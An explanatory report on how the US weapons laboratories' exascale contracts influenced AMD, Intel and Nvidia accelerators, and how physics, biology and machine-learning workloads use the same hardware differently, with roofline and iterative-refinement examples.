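The laboratories had a good reason to want the MI300A. Weapons codes are multiphysics codes, which calculate several kinds of physics and pass results between them. Some of these calculations suit a GPU, while others branch too often and run better on a CPU. If the two processors have separate memories, the program has to copy data each time it switches between them. On Aurora, the link between a CPU and a GPU carries 64 gigabytes per second, so copying 64 gigabytes takes a second. The memory in an MI300A can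 deliver the same amount in about 12 milliseconds, and both processors read it directly, without copying. Ramesh Pankajakshan of Livermore explains in Auten and Epperly's *The Road to El Capitan* that programmers used to have to pick one processor and stay on it. Now they can run each calculation on the processor that suits it best.

The finished chip has six GPU pieces and three CPU pieces stacked on four base pieces, with eight stacks of memory around them. Hill (2025) says in *Scaling El Capitan* that the needs of the weapons laboratories' multiphysics codes informed the design, but it is hard to tell how much. AMD had the basic idea before it had the contracts, so the laboratories can't take credit for that. They funded research while the chip was still impossible to manufacture, and then ordered more than 44,000 chips.

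Smith and colleagues write that demand for machine learning also steered AMD's plans for its second exascale generation. Each compute unit in the MI300A does twice as many FP16 matrix operations per clock cycle as one in the MI250X, and it also supports FP8, at twice its FP16 rate. The double-precision matrix rate of each unit did not change. AMD also designed the base pieces so that it could replace the CPU pieces with more GPU pieces and sell the result, the MI300X, to AI companies.

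### Getting the codes to run

Getting the laboratories' programs to run on new chips also shaped what AMD sold. Sandia's engineers worked through three generations of prototype. On the first, their more complex routines repeatedly crashed AMD's compiler, the program that translates source code into instructions for the chip. AMD sped up its revisions, releasing new software almost every week for long stretches. After each release, Sandia rebuilt a five-million-line collection of mathematical software and checked that it still gave correct answers.

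In September 2023 AMD's compiler began to support the MI300A, a chip Sandia did not yet have. Sandia's engineers compiled their codes for it anyway, found faults and sent AMD corrections. When test chips arrived that December, the codes ran on the first day. A joint team from the three weapons laboratories, AMD and HPE met regularly to pass on faults and requests. James Elliot of Sandia compares the laboratories to racing drivers, who run into problems that ordinary drivers never see. Sandia News claims that the laboratory's code teams now have lasting influence over AMD's software plans. Sandia is not a neutral source, but the faults and fixes are specific enough to make some influence credible.

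Livermore had also made its own codes easier to move between processors. When it adapted them to Sierra's Nvidia GPUs, it wrote a library called RAJA, which lets a programmer write a loop once and compile it for different processors. According to Hill, moving four major codes to the El Capitan prototypes then took between a twelfth and a forty-first of the staff time it had taken to move them to Sierra. Portable code gives a laboratory more bargaining power because the laboratory can threaten to buy from another supplier.

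El Capitan reached 1.742 exaflops on Linpack in November 2024, or 62 per cent of its peak, on about 30 megawatts. The laboratories' own codes have gained less over Sierra than Linpack has. One MI300A is 7.1 times as fast on Linpack as one of Sierra's GPUs, but its memory bandwidth is only 4.2 times as high. A fusion benchmark with MARBL, a new Livermore code, ran 2.35 times as fast per node. The 98-billion-cell mixing simulation that took up almost all of Sierra in 2018 ran twice as fast on half as many nodes, a fourfold gain per node.

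El Capitan has about 2.6 times as many nodes as Sierra and 22 times its peak speed. But even if the programs scaled perfectly, it would run the mixing problem only about ten times as fast as Sierra and the MARBL fusion benchmark about six times as fast. Terri Quinn of Livermore had promised at least ten times Sierra's performance on average, HPCwire (2022) reported. The mixing problem would roughly meet that target and the fusion benchmark would fall short, though programmers are still tuning the codes.

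### Aurora

Argonne had at least as much influence over its chip as Livermore had over the MI300A, and the result was much worse. In the first CORAL round, Argonne chose Intel as the main contractor. The first Aurora, planned for 2018, was to reach 180 petaflops using Knights Hill, an Intel processor with many small CPU cores. Intel abandoned Knights Hill in 2017, and the department changed the contract to an exascale machine for 2021. Intel would build it with Cray around a new GPU, Ponte Vecchio.

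According to *Aurora* (Allen, Anchell and colleagues, 2025), a paper by staff of Argonne, Intel and HPE, Intel designed its Ponte Vecchio GPU "from the outset" for the needs of the Aurora supercomputer. The GPU's general-purpose arithmetic units are as fast in double precision as in single. Intel put its fast double precision in these units rather than in the matrix units because more scientific programs could use it there. After early modelling of the whole machine, Intel also chose a version of the CPU with enough cores to keep data moving between the GPUs and the network, and with 64 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory in the package.

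Ponte Vecchio was hard to build. It has over 100 billion transistors spread across many pieces of silicon made with several manufacturing processes. In 2020 Intel disclosed that its next process was about a year behind schedule, and it turned to the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC for the pieces that do the main calculations. The CPU was also late. By 2022, when Frontier was already running, HPCwire noted that Aurora had gone through "several reconceptualizations" and that its completion date was still unclear. Intel and HPE finished installing the nodes in June 2023, and Aurora passed an exaflop in May 2024.

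| Machine | Accelerator | First exaflop result | Linpack speed (exaflops) | Power (megawatts) | Megawatts per exaflop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | AMD MI250X | May 2022 | 1.10 | 21.1 | 19 |
| Aurora | Intel Ponte Vecchio | May 2024 | 1.01 | 38.7 | 38 |
| El Capitan | AMD MI300A | November 2024 | 1.74 | about 30 | 17 |

Aurora's Linpack run did not use every node, so the table understates its full speed, but the power figure is still about twice the department's target. Other parts of the machine worked well. Its storage software, DAOS, which Intel developed partly under the research contracts, ranked first among production systems on a standard test. The network also came partly out of those contracts and is the same type as in the two AMD machines.

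Intel cancelled Rialto Bridge, the planned successor to Ponte Vecchio, in March 2023, and said in January 2025 that it would use the next design, Falcon Shores, only for internal testing. Argonne's programmers had spent years preparing codes for a line of chips that ended with their own machine. They can reuse much of that work on other companies' chips, because Intel's compilers support programming standards that also work on those chips.

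AMD and Intel both wanted to stack many pieces of silicon in one package. AMD dropped its most ambitious versions when it saw it could not manufacture them in time. It used separate chips in Frontier and brought the combined chip back for a later machine. Intel tried to build the full stacked design in one step, with a manufacturing process that was not ready. Intel also had few other customers for its chip, while AMD could sell closely related chips to AI companies. Argonne could not influence Intel's factories or its sales.

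The Department of Energy had protected itself against this kind of failure by requiring, in its rules for CORAL-2, that Frontier at Oak Ridge have a different architecture from Aurora. Intel's delays with Aurora therefore did not hold up Frontier.

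## How much of today's AI hardware can be traced to the laboratories?

The exascale contracts clearly affected AMD's and Intel's accelerators, but most AI developers use Nvidia GPUs, and none of the three exascale machines uses them. The case that the laboratories shaped AI hardware therefore rests largely on earlier features of Nvidia's chips and on the parts around a chip, such as memory, networks and cooling. Nvidia itself sometimes credits the laboratories. *The Great Flip*, a company article about GPUs in science, says "the seeds were planted with Titan", Oak Ridge's 2012 machine.

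The laboratories may have influenced AI hardware by funding technology that nobody else would have paid for, by speeding up technology that was coming anyway, or by keeping a second supplier in business so that buyers had an alternative to the market leader.

The Department of Energy's rules make it hard to show that any technology exists because of its funding. According to its *Class Advance Waiver of the Government's Domestic and Foreign Patent Rights*, a legal document for the 2012 FastForward contracts, the department did not intend to fund near-term features already on a company's product plans. But each project also had to appeal to other buyers, so a company might well have developed the same technology later with its own money.

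| Feature | Who paid for it | Early large use | Who else wanted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast double precision and error correction in GPUs | Nvidia | Tianhe-1A, China, 2010 | Universities, finance, data centres |
| NVLink | Nvidia, with IBM | Summit and Sierra, 2018 | AI developers |
| High-bandwidth memory | AMD and the memory maker SK Hynix | AMD gaming cards, 2015 | Gamers, then AI developers |
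| Tensor cores | Nvidia | Summit and Sierra, 2018 | AI developers |
| Liquid cooling | Many companies | Supercomputers of the 1980s | Data centres |
| Slingshot network | Cray, HPE and the department | The exascale machines | Other supercomputer centres |
| AMD's GPU software | AMD, with laboratory staff time | Frontier, 2022 | Buyers who want an alternative to Nvidia |

### Double precision and error correction

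Nvidia's G80 chip of 2006 had no double precision. Fermi, which Nvidia announced in September 2009, had substantial double-precision capability and could also correct memory bits that had flipped by accident. Such errors are rare in a single GPU but frequent in a machine with thousands of them. In *Evolution of the Graphics Processing Unit (GPU)*, Dally, Keckler and Kirk attribute both features to feedback from people who used GPUs for general computing. Dally is Nvidia's chief scientist, and Kirk is a former one.

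Oak Ridge was a prominent member of that group. Jeff Nichols, who ran its computing directorate, joined Nvidia's chief executive on stage at the Fermi launch, and the laboratory announced plans for a Fermi machine, according to PC Perspective's *Oak Ridge National Laboratory Looks to NVIDIA “Fermi” Architecture For New Supercomputer* (2009). Nvidia had already designed the chip by then, so the announcement can't have caused the features, though earlier conversations with the laboratory might have.

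Fermi had supporters besides Oak Ridge. MacTech (2009) listed Bloomberg and Microsoft among them and described error correction as a critical requirement for data centres as well as supercomputing centres. NVIDIA (2009) counted its GPUs in a quarter of the booths at that year's main supercomputing conference. The first Fermi supercomputer to lead the world ranking was Chinese.

One outside observer supports the idea that scientific users changed the chip. Real-Time Rendering, a site for graphics programmers, noted at the time that Fermi looked significantly more expensive to make than AMD's rival chip, and that Nvidia had devoted some of the extra area to features such as double precision that most graphics programs would not use. Nvidia was evidently giving up chip area to win customers outside gaming. The US laboratories' influence is much harder to separate from that of the other customers.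 Error correction became useful for AI training, which can occupy thousands of GPUs for weeks, but fast double precision did not.

### NVLink and tensor cores

NVLink is a fast connection between processors. Without it, data travel between a CPU and a GPU over PCI Express, the ordinary connection inside a desktop computer. When the department announced Summit and Sierra in November 2014, Gupta's *What Is NVLink?*, a post on Nvidia's blog, called NVLink the "backbone" of both machines and promised transfers 5 to 12 times as fast as PCI Express. But Nvidia had developed NVLink with IBM and introduced it that March, according to eWeek's *IBM, Nvidia Get $325 Million to Build 2 Supercomputers*, so the design was under way before the department announced the order.

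Public money may have helped with the groundwork for NVLink. Nvidia received $12.4 million under FastForward, as Engadget's *NVIDIA scores $12.4 million contract from the DOE* reported. It received another $8.5 million in 2013 to continue the contract's research on connections between processors, according to CDRinfo's *U.S. Government Awards NVIDIA $8.5M for Exascale Research* (2013). The timing is consistent with this research having led to NVLink, but isn't enough to prove it.

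Nvidia has given two explanations of NVLink's purpose. In 2014 Gupta presented it as a way to supply data to GPUs in supercomputers. By 2021 Dally and colleagues were presenting it as a response to deep learning, because it let developers spread the training of one model over many GPUs. Physics codes on Summit and Sierra needed the link between CPU and GPU, while AI developers mainly needed the links between GPUs. The strongest argument for the laboratories' influence is that a large order, placed years ahead, made NVLink a safer investment and perhaps brought it to market sooner.

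The laboratories can take little credit for the tensor core, which first appeared in Nvidia's Volta chip in 2017. One tensor-core instruction multiplies two 4-by-4 matrices of 16-bit numbers and adds the result to a third matrix, which takes 128 operations. The most complex arithmetic instruction on Nvidia's 2012 chips did two operations for each number it produced. A chip spends energy fetching and decoding every instruction, so doing more arithmetic per instruction saves a lot of energy.

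Nvidia's launch announcement for Volta describes tensor cores as "designed to speed AI workloads" (republished by the Edge AI and Vision Alliance as *NVIDIA Launches Revolutionary Volta GPU Platform*). The laboratories had chosen Volta three years earlier, and Gupta's post about their two machines does not mention AI. Summit, one of the two, nevertheless has a peak speed of 3.3 exaflops in low-precision FP16, over 16 times its FP64 peak of 200 petaflops (Bland, 2018, *Summit Update*).

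The tensor core is also the feature AI depends on most. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, considers it central to the GPU's rapid progress in deep learning. Dally and colleagues calculate that the speed of a single Nvidia GPU at running trained neural networks rose 317-fold between 2012 and 2020, and they credit most of the gain to new number formats and instructions for deep learning. So the largest improvement in AI chips came from a change the laboratories had not asked for and many of their codes could not use.

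### Memory

AMD developed high-bandwidth memory with SK Hynix and first sold it in 2015 in a graphics card for PC gamers. The laboratories were keen early buyers. On Summit and Sierra, programs whose data fitted into this memory gained the most, according to *The Design, Deployment, and Evaluation of the CORAL Pre-Exascale Systems*.

The weapons laboratories have a stronger claim to the next kind of memory. They are paying Nvidia to study stacking memory directly on top of the GPU, where data would travel a much shorter distance than from stacks beside it. Nvidia wanted permission to manufacture any resulting products abroad, so it had to explain its plans to the government. In the Department of Energy's *Request by NVIDIA Corporation (NVIDIA) for Waiver of United States Manufacture* (2023), the company says successful results would go into its standard commercial products, and that manufacture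 was probably at least four years away. It also agreed not to make the GPUs in China, Russia, North Korea or Iran.

This is unusually good evidence, because a legal document recorded who was paying, and for what, before any product existed, though there is still no product. AMD dropped a similar arrangement from its exascale design partly because the memory would have trapped the GPU's heat. Heat remains one of the main problems in the second round of the work, which Sandia National Laboratories announced in May 2026 in *Sandia and NVIDIA explore new advanced memory architectures*. AMD also has a memory project with the three laboratories, according to Sandia's *Computing Collaborations*. If stacked memory reaches the market, the laboratories will be able to prove that they paid for early research, but it will be harder to prove that AI companies, which also need more memory bandwidth, would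 not have paid for it a few years later.

### Cooling and networks

According to Republic World's *As Chip Industry Chases AI, US National Labs Look to Newcomers*, Sandia started urging Intel, AMD and Nvidia to work on liquid cooling more than a decade ago, when the idea was exotic. The article gives no details of these requests. Liquid cooling was already in use by 1985, when Cray immersed the circuits of its Cray-2 in liquid.

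Rising power use is a simpler explanation for the spread of liquid cooling. The largest version of the V100, the first Volta GPU, drew 300 watts in 2017. HigherGov, a database of government awards, lists a later grant to Nvidia for cooling servers whose GPUs draw 1,000 watts each. At that power, chip makers would have needed liquid cooling even if Sandia had not asked for it, though Sandia may have got them to start earlier.

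The laboratories can prove much more about their role in Slingshot, the network in all three exascale machines. The Exascale Computing Project traces it through successive contracts, first at Cray and then at HPE, and names the two chips that PathForward helped to pay for. The government therefore funded identifiable parts of a product that HPE later sold. But Slingshot is a minor part of AI hardware. Nvidia's own AI cluster of 2021, Selene, connected its 560 servers with a competing network, InfiniBand, which Summit also used.

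### AMD as a second supplier

AMD had almost no share of the data-centre GPU market in 2019, when the weapons laboratories committed to its chips. In 2024 it reported over $5 billion in data-centre GPU sales, most of them to AI customers.

The laboratories were a guaranteed buyer for AMD's data-centre GPUs when few others were interested, and they demanded a lot from its programmers. AMD itself did not need them to survive, since it had a healthy business in CPUs and games consoles. Mike Schulte of AMD told the Exascale Computing Project that early feedback from the laboratories helped to drive the company's whole software strategy. The compiler that Sandia tested on physics codes also compiles AI programs.

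The laboratories' influence on AMD had limits, because AI developers also depend on much software that physicists never use, and AMD had to build that for other customers. No one knows whether AMD would have entered the AI market without the laboratories once the profits became obvious, but it would at least have started later and with less experience of running thousands of GPUs. The influence on AMD still seems the best supported of the laboratories' effects on AI hardware.

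### Games, CUDA and the 2012 breakthrough

The opposing case starts with video games. Dally and colleagues count more than 60 companies founded to make 3D graphics chips for PCs. By the mid-2000s, a gaming GPU could perform up to 108 billion single-precision operations per second, compared with 8 billion for a CPU of the time. Scientists adopted GPUs for this speed, which gamers' purchases had already funded.

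Parallel chips would have spread even without the laboratories. Until about 2004, each new generation of transistors could run faster without increasing the power used by a chip of the same size. When this stopped, chipmakers used the extra transistors to put more cores on each chip, as the National Academies describe.

No laboratory ordered the work Nvidia did to make GPUs easier to program and to teach people how to program them. Early GPUs were very hard to use for anything but graphics, because programmers had to write their calculations as instructions for drawing triangles. In 2006 Nvidia launched CUDA, which let them write something close to ordinary C. Nvidia also paid universities to teach CUDA, and Kirk helped to create a course at the University of Illinois that grew into a standard textbook.

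However, the Department of Energy did pay for some of the research behind CUDA. *Government, University, & Industry Cooperation* (Dally, 2025), a set of slides for the National Science Board, lists a 2001 Stanford project on a "streaming supercomputer" as funded by the department. The project produced a programming language, Brook, which researchers later adapted to GPUs. Brook's main developer, Ian Buck, joined Nvidia in 2004 and helped to create CUDA there. Dally summed up the process as "we put it in a student's head, we ship the student", in a talk reported in *The “Secret Sauce” of Silicon Valley* (Gill, 2025). Dally himself advised Nvidia on the design of the G80 from 2003, while still at Stanford.

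This may be the department's most important contribution to AI hardware, and it came from a university grant rather than an order for a supercomputer. The people and dates are easy to check. But the Pentagon's research agency had funded Dally's earlier work on the same ideas, so the department deserves only part of the credit for funding them.

The department's large GPU machines came too late to start the AI boom. AlexNet, the neural network that transformed image recognition in 2012, won its contest in the same autumn that Titan first appeared in the supercomputer ranking. It had trained for five to six days on two GeForce 580 gaming cards. These used Fermi chips, but Nvidia sold the gaming version without error correction and with slowed double precision, so AlexNet did without the two features scientific users had asked for.

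The laboratories also had far more influence over some designs that never became important for AI. Livermore took part in Blue Gene from an early stage, and IBM modified the Cell chip for Roadrunner. Argonne chose Intel's many-core Xeon Phi line for the first version of Aurora. Intel later sold one Xeon Phi chip for training neural networks, but by 2017 programmers had settled on CUDA, according to Jon Peddie Research's *Part III The Evolution to AI GPUs*. These cases suggest that support from the laboratories was not enough on its own to create successful AI hardware.

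### The money

Over eight years, the government spent just more than $457 million on the five rounds of exascale research contracts. Nvidia reported $12.9 billion of research and development in its financial year to January 2025, and AMD reported $6.5 billion for 2024. At those rates, the two companies together spend $457 million in about nine days. Nvidia's data-centre sales in the same financial year were $115.2 billion, or about $457 million every day and a half.

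This comparison understates the laboratories' influence because both companies were much smaller when the contracts began. Nvidia then spent a little over $1 billion a year on research, and its FastForward contract paid about $6 million a year, or roughly half a per cent of that. AMD, by contrast, was cutting its research budget, which had fallen to about $1 billion by 2014, when it won a $32 million contract for FastForward 2. The contract was worth about 3 per cent of a year's budget and was reserved for long-term work. Such funding can save a project when managers are looking for things to cancel.

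The laboratories also bought at a discount. Summit cost about $205 million and had 27,648 V100 GPUs, or $7,400 per GPU, including its share of the rest of the machine. Nvidia's DGX-1, a server for AI developers with eight of the same GPUs, listed at $149,000, or $18,600 per GPU (AIwire, 2017). Large AI customers surely negotiated discounts too, but the gap suggests why Nvidia would listen to those customers. Dongarra, Reed and Gannon, who have all spent their careers in scientific computing, write in *Ride the Wave, Build the Future* (2026) that the centre of gravity in advanced computing has moved to the largest AI platforms.

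### What independent evidence would look like

Nearly all the testimony about the contracts comes from the laboratories and the companies they paid. Both have reasons to praise the contracts, since the laboratories need future budgets and the companies need future orders. Some of their claims are modest, though. Terri Quinn of Livermore told the Exascale Computing Project that the department can influence industry "for the portion of the market we represent". The laboratories' final assessment of PathForward reviews the results company by company, but the public version omits proprietary details, which would include much of what an outsider needs to check it.

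Patents would be a good source of evidence. American patents on inventions made with federal money normally have to acknowledge that funding, so a researcher could count how many of Nvidia's patents on NVLink or stacked memory mention a Department of Energy contract. Companies also had to write detailed technical reports for FastForward. The Department of Energy agreed to keep the companies' data from the public for up to five years, and that period has ended for the first round.

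Patents and reports would show what the laboratories' money paid for. To find out whether it changed a company's products, a researcher would need the company's product plans from just before and just after a contract. If the planned release of a feature moved from 2020 to 2017, the contract probably brought it forward. If neither the company nor any competitor had planned the feature before the contract, the laboratories could reasonably claim to have caused it. Former employees who no longer depend on the company or the laboratories could help fill gaps in the records, as could engineers at companies that bid for the contracts and lost.

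## Which calculations do weapons, biology and machine learning have in common?

Weapons codes, biology programs and AI models can all run on the same accelerator, but they use different parts of it. Neural networks mostly multiply matrices, while most physics codes do little of that and spend much of their running time fetching numbers from memory.

Phil Colella, an expert in scientific computing, identified seven numerical methods that he thought would matter to science and engineering for at least another decade. People called them dwarfs because there were seven, according to *Roofline* (Williams, Waterman and Patterson, 2008). Teaching slides from NTNU, a Norwegian university, list them as dense matrices, sparse matrices, regular grids, irregular grids, particles, Monte Carlo sampling and spectral methods, which rely on Fourier transforms. A group at Berkeley extended the list to 13 in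 *The Landscape of Parallel Computing Research* and defined a dwarf as a method that "captures a pattern of computation and communication". The definition doesn't depend on subject matter, so a heart simulation and a gas simulation can belong to the same dwarf and suit the same chip.

### Six kinds of numerical work

The table groups the two kinds of grid together. Its physics column names open proxy applications. *FP64 Performance and the Limits of Ozaki Emulation on HPC Systems* (Świrydowicz, Malaya and colleagues, 2026) matches these applications to their scientific subjects.

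| Kind of work | Physics proxy application | Biology | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense matrices | Laghos (hydrodynamics), small matrices only | CoMet, which compares genetic variants | Almost every layer of a neural network |
| Sparse matrices | TeaLeaf (heat conduction) | HipMCL, which groups related proteins | Networks that work on graphs |
| Grids | CloverLeaf and PENNANT (hydrodynamics) | Cardioid, which simulates the heart's electrical activity | Image filters |
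| Particles | LAMMPS (materials) | NAMD, which simulates proteins and viruses | No close equivalent |
| Monte Carlo | XSBench (neutrons in reactors) | Radiation doses in cancer treatment | Random choice of the next word |
| Fourier transforms | None in this set | Long-range forces between atoms | A few weather models |

A dense matrix has few zeros. Programs multiply such matrices and also use them to solve large sets of linear equations, which is what Linpack tests. The program subtracts a multiple of the first equation from each of the others to remove the first unknown from them. It does the same with the second unknown, and so on, until the last equation has only one unknown left, and then it solves for the unknowns from last to first. If the program removes the unknowns in large blocks, nearly all of this work becomes matrix multiplication. Physics codes seldom have to solve one huge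 dense system, because a cell in a mesh directly affects only the cells around it. Laghos does multiply dense matrices, but they are small, and each describes a single cell.

Sparse matrices arise when each unknown depends on only a few others, so almost every entry is zero. A program stores only the nonzero entries and their columns. To multiply the matrix by a list of numbers, it reads an entry, looks up the matching number in the list, multiplies the two and adds the result to a running total. It uses each entry once, and the lookups go to scattered places in memory. AI chips also have a "sparse" mode, but it is of little use in physics, where the positions of the zeros depend on the mesh. On AMD's MI300A, the chip in El Capitan, the mode depends on a fixed pattern of zeros in every group of four numbers, according to Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, and it works only in the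 lower precisions.

On a grid, each new value depends on the old values nearby. In a simple three-dimensional case, the program adds up the values of a cell's six neighbours and subtracts six times the cell's own value. CloverLeaf does more complicated versions of this on a fixed grid. PENNANT uses an irregular mesh that moves with the material, so it also has to look up which cells are neighbours. An image filter in a neural network combines each pixel with the pixels around it in much the same way. But a network applies many filters to many layers of an image at once, and programmers can rearrange this work into one large matrix multiplication. They can do little of this rearranging in a hydrodynamics code with a handful of numbers per cell.

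Particle codes such as LAMMPS find the neighbours of each atom, calculate the force from each neighbour, add them up, move the atom a tiny distance and repeat. A step usually covers one or two femtoseconds (10^-15 seconds), so simulating a microsecond takes at least 500 million steps, which must run in order however many processors are used. Attention, a stage in language models, is a bit like a particle problem because it compares each word in a text with the others, but it makes the comparison by matrix multiplication.

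A Monte Carlo transport code follows one neutron at a time. It draws a random distance to the next collision and looks up how readily the material absorbs or scatters a neutron of that energy. Then it draws another random number to decide what happens, and it continues until the neutron disappears or escapes. The average over many neutrons gives the answer. The error shrinks with the square root of their number, so halving it takes four times as many. XSBench imitates the table lookups, which land in unpredictable places and leave the processor waiting for memory. A language model also draws a random number to pick each word, but this is a trivial part of its work. (Kripke, another proxy application, handles transport without random numbers. It takes a fixed set of directions and sweeps across the mesh along each of them.)

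A Fourier transform rewrites the values on a grid as a sum of waves, and some equations are much easier to solve in that form. In three dimensions, the program transforms every line of values along the first axis, then the second, then the third. A large machine spreads the grid over many nodes, so the nodes have to swap nearly all their data between stages. Molecular dynamics also needs Fourier transforms to calculate electric forces, which reach too far for a list of neighbouring atoms to capture.

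Programmers partly choose which dwarf a program belongs to. Slides from USENIX, a computing association, show six ways to solve one problem using grids, sparse matrices or Fourier transforms, all of which should give the same answer. If a chip is much faster at one kind of work, programmers have a reason to recast their problems as that kind of work.

### Arithmetic intensity and the roofline

A program can't finish before the chip has done all the arithmetic, or before the memory has moved all the data. If the two happen at the same time, the slower one determines the running time:

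time = the larger of (operations ÷ peak speed) and (bytes ÷ bandwidth)

Speed is the number of operations divided by the time, so

attainable speed = the smaller of (peak speed) and (bandwidth × operations per byte)

A program's arithmetic intensity is the number of operations it performs per byte of memory traffic. On a graph of attainable speed against intensity, the line climbs and then goes flat, and Williams and colleagues named it the roofline after that shape. The line flattens at the ridge point, where the intensity equals the peak speed divided by the memory bandwidth. Below that intensity, memory limits a program's speed, and above it the limit is arithmetic.

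The MI300A has a peak double-precision speed of 61.3 teraflops in its general-purpose units and 122.6 teraflops in its matrix units, according to AMD, and its memory moves up to 5.3 trillion bytes per second. The ridge points are therefore about 12 operations per byte for the general-purpose units (61.3 ÷ 5.3) and about 23 for the matrix units (122.6 ÷ 5.3).

The simple grid update above takes seven operations per cell. Kwack (2026) calculates its memory traffic in *Roofline Performance Model*, a set of training slides from Argonne. The program reads seven numbers and writes one, which would be 64 bytes. But neighbouring cells share most of these numbers, so with a good cache, ideally only one number per cell is read from memory and one is written back. That is 16 bytes, which gives an intensity of 7 ÷ 16, or 0.44. The attainable speed on an MI300A is then 0.44 × 5.3, or about 2.3 teraflops.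 This is 4 per cent of what the general-purpose units can do, and faster arithmetic units would not increase it.

Multiplying two 10,000-by-10,000 matrices, by contrast, takes about 2 trillion operations on 2.4 billion bytes of data. If every number crossed from memory only once, the intensity would be 833 operations per byte. The chip's largest cache holds about a tenth of the data, so the program works through the matrices in square blocks. Multiplying two blocks b numbers wide takes 2b³ operations and brings in 16b² bytes, for an intensity of b ÷ 8. Blocks 200 numbers wide take up only 320 kilobytes each and have an intensity of 25, which is past the ridge point. The multiplication can therefore run at up to 122.6 teraflops, about 53 times as fast as the grid update on the same chip.

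| Calculation | Operations per byte | Upper limit on an MI300A (teraflops) |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse matrix times a list, FP64 | 0.17–0.25 | 0.9–1.3 |
| Grid update with 7 points, FP64 | 0.33–0.50 | 1.7–2.7 |
| Three-dimensional Fourier transform, FP64 | 1.1–1.6 | 5.8–8.7 |
| Language model writing for one user, BF16 | about 1 | 5.3 |
| Large matrix multiplication, FP64 | 25 or more | 122.6 |
| Large matrix multiplication, BF16 | 200 or more | 980.6 |

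Williams and colleagues gave the first three intensities for processors of 2008. These figures still roughly apply because they depend more on the program and the caches than on the chip's speed. BF16, or bfloat16, is a 16-bit format with the range of FP32 but only two or three decimal digits of precision. AMD lists the MI300A's peak BF16 speed as 980.6 teraflops, eight times its best double-precision speed.

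In the fourth row, a language model produces the next word for a single user by multiplying each of its weights by one number and adding the result to a total. Each weight takes up two bytes and needs two operations, so the intensity is about 1 operation per byte, and the chip reaches only half a per cent of its BF16 peak. Serving 200 users at once lets the chip use each weight 200 times per fetch, which raises the intensity past the ridge point. Training usually stays above that point too, because it processes huge amounts of text in parallel. Memory bandwidth therefore matters as much for some AI work as it does for a hydrodynamics code, so AI developers also have good reasons to pay for it.

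The roofline is an upper bound, and many programs fall well short of it. Monte Carlo lookups wait for individual memory reads, a delay that bandwidth figures don't capture. Deep-learning programs also fall short of peak speed, because they mix instructions with different limits. For the Volta GPU, Kwack gives these limits as about 100 teraflops for tensor-core instructions and 15 or 7.5 for ordinary single-precision ones. Kwack also notes that a slow program can still make good use of the machine if it runs close to the sloping part of the roofline.

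For years, ridge points rose further above what physics codes can reach. When AMD went from two cores to four in its Opteron processors without adding memory bandwidth, the ridge point rose from 1.0 to 4.4, and the MI300A's is around 12. The newest AI chips have reversed this trend, but in a way that doesn't help physics codes. Nvidia's B300 has so little double-precision hardware that its ridge point is 0.16, according to *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)* (Matsuoka, 2026). Its memory could supply enough data for a grid update to run at 4 teraflops, but its double-precision units reach only 1.3. Memory therefore limits physics codes only on chips with enough double-precision hardware to keep up with it.

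### Biology on laboratory machines

The program CoMet, described in *Attacking the Opioid Epidemic* (Joubert, Weighill and colleagues, 2018), is the clearest case of scientists recasting a problem to fit AI hardware. It searches for genetic variants that tend to occur together, in studies of chronic pain and addiction among other subjects. A million variants form about 500 billion pairs to compare, and CoMet can also compare variants three at a time.

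Comparing two variants mostly means counting the people who have both. Suppose we record whether each of four people has a variant (1) or doesn't (0). Variant A gives the list (1, 0, 1, 1) and variant B gives (1, 1, 0, 1). Multiplying the matching entries and adding the results gives 1 + 0 + 0 + 1 = 2, so two people have both. A program calculates each entry in a matrix product the same way. If each variant is a row in a table, multiplying the table by its transpose (the same table with rows and columns swapped) gives the counts for every pair at once.

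Low precision introduces no error in this calculation. FP16 stores small whole numbers exactly, and a 32-bit running total stays exact up to about 16.7 million, far more than the number of people in most genetic studies. Using tensor cores on Summit, CoMet reached over 2.3 exaops (10^18 operations per second), about 70 per cent of the machine's FP16 peak and more than 11 times its double-precision peak. Few scientific problems fit the hardware this well, because few have data made up of small whole numbers.

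Molecular dynamics is more typical. Casalino, Dommer and colleagues (2021), in *AI-driven multiscale simulations illuminate mechanisms of SARS-CoV-2 spike dynamics*, used NAMD on Summit to simulate the coronavirus's complete outer envelope, a system of 305 million atoms. They also trained neural networks on the results to help choose which shapes of the spike protein to explore further. The project therefore used one machine for two quite different calculations, the forces between particles in the simulation and the matrix multiplication in the networks. Programs like NAMD commonly calculate individual forces in single precision and save higher precision for the totals, so they depend less on FP64 than weapons codes do.

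Some biology has moved over to machine learning entirely. In *GenSLMs* (2022), Zvyagin, Brace and colleagues, a team led from Argonne, trained a family of language models on genomes instead of text. They used 110 million gene sequences from bacteria and similar microbes, followed by 1.5 million coronavirus genomes, so that the models could flag worrying new variants. In *MProt-DPO* (2024), Dharuman, Hippe and colleagues trained models to propose new versions of proteins, using measurements and simulations to teach them which versions were better. They ran the work on five supercomputers, one of them Aurora, and sustained up to 4.11 exaflops in mixed precision, a rate no machine in the world can reach in double precision. A protein model of this kind uses the hardware in almost the same way as a chatbot does.

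Livermore also has a machine for such work. Tuolumne, a smaller, unclassified companion to El Capitan with the same chips, is meant for biosecurity and drug discovery, along with climate and earthquake modelling, according to Digital Engineering's *AMD Powers Fast Supercomputer, El Capitan* (2024).

### Rough answers and exact corrections

Physics codes can sometimes use the low-precision units even when the final answer has to be accurate to 16 digits, through a method called iterative refinement. Suppose a chip can work with only two digits and has to solve 7x = 1. It approximates 1/7 as 0.14, which is the first answer. A high-precision check gives 7 × 0.14 = 0.98, which is 0.02 too small. Multiplying this shortfall by the same 0.14 gives a correction of 0.0028, so the second answer is 0.1428. The program then repeats the check and the correction.

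| Round | Answer | Shortfall from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.1428 | 0.0004 |
| 2 | 0.142856 | 0.000008 |
| 3 | 0.14285712 | 0.00000016 |

The true value is 0.14285714 to eight places. Every round cuts the error fiftyfold, although the rough 0.14 never gets any better.

With n equations instead of one, a large matrix takes the place of the 7. Most of the arithmetic goes into splitting this matrix into two triangular ones, which takes about 2n³/3 operations in low precision. Each check takes only about 2n² operations, in double precision. *HPL and HPL-MxP at Exascale on Aurora* (Goto, Ibeid and colleagues, 2026) describes solving a system with 57.7 million unknowns this way. At that size, the split takes about 19 million times as many operations as one check. Aurora's GPUs did the split in BF16, while the CPUs handled the checks and corrections in FP64. BF16 numbers take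 up a quarter of the space of FP64 numbers, so the matrix could also be twice as wide as in the standard Linpack run.

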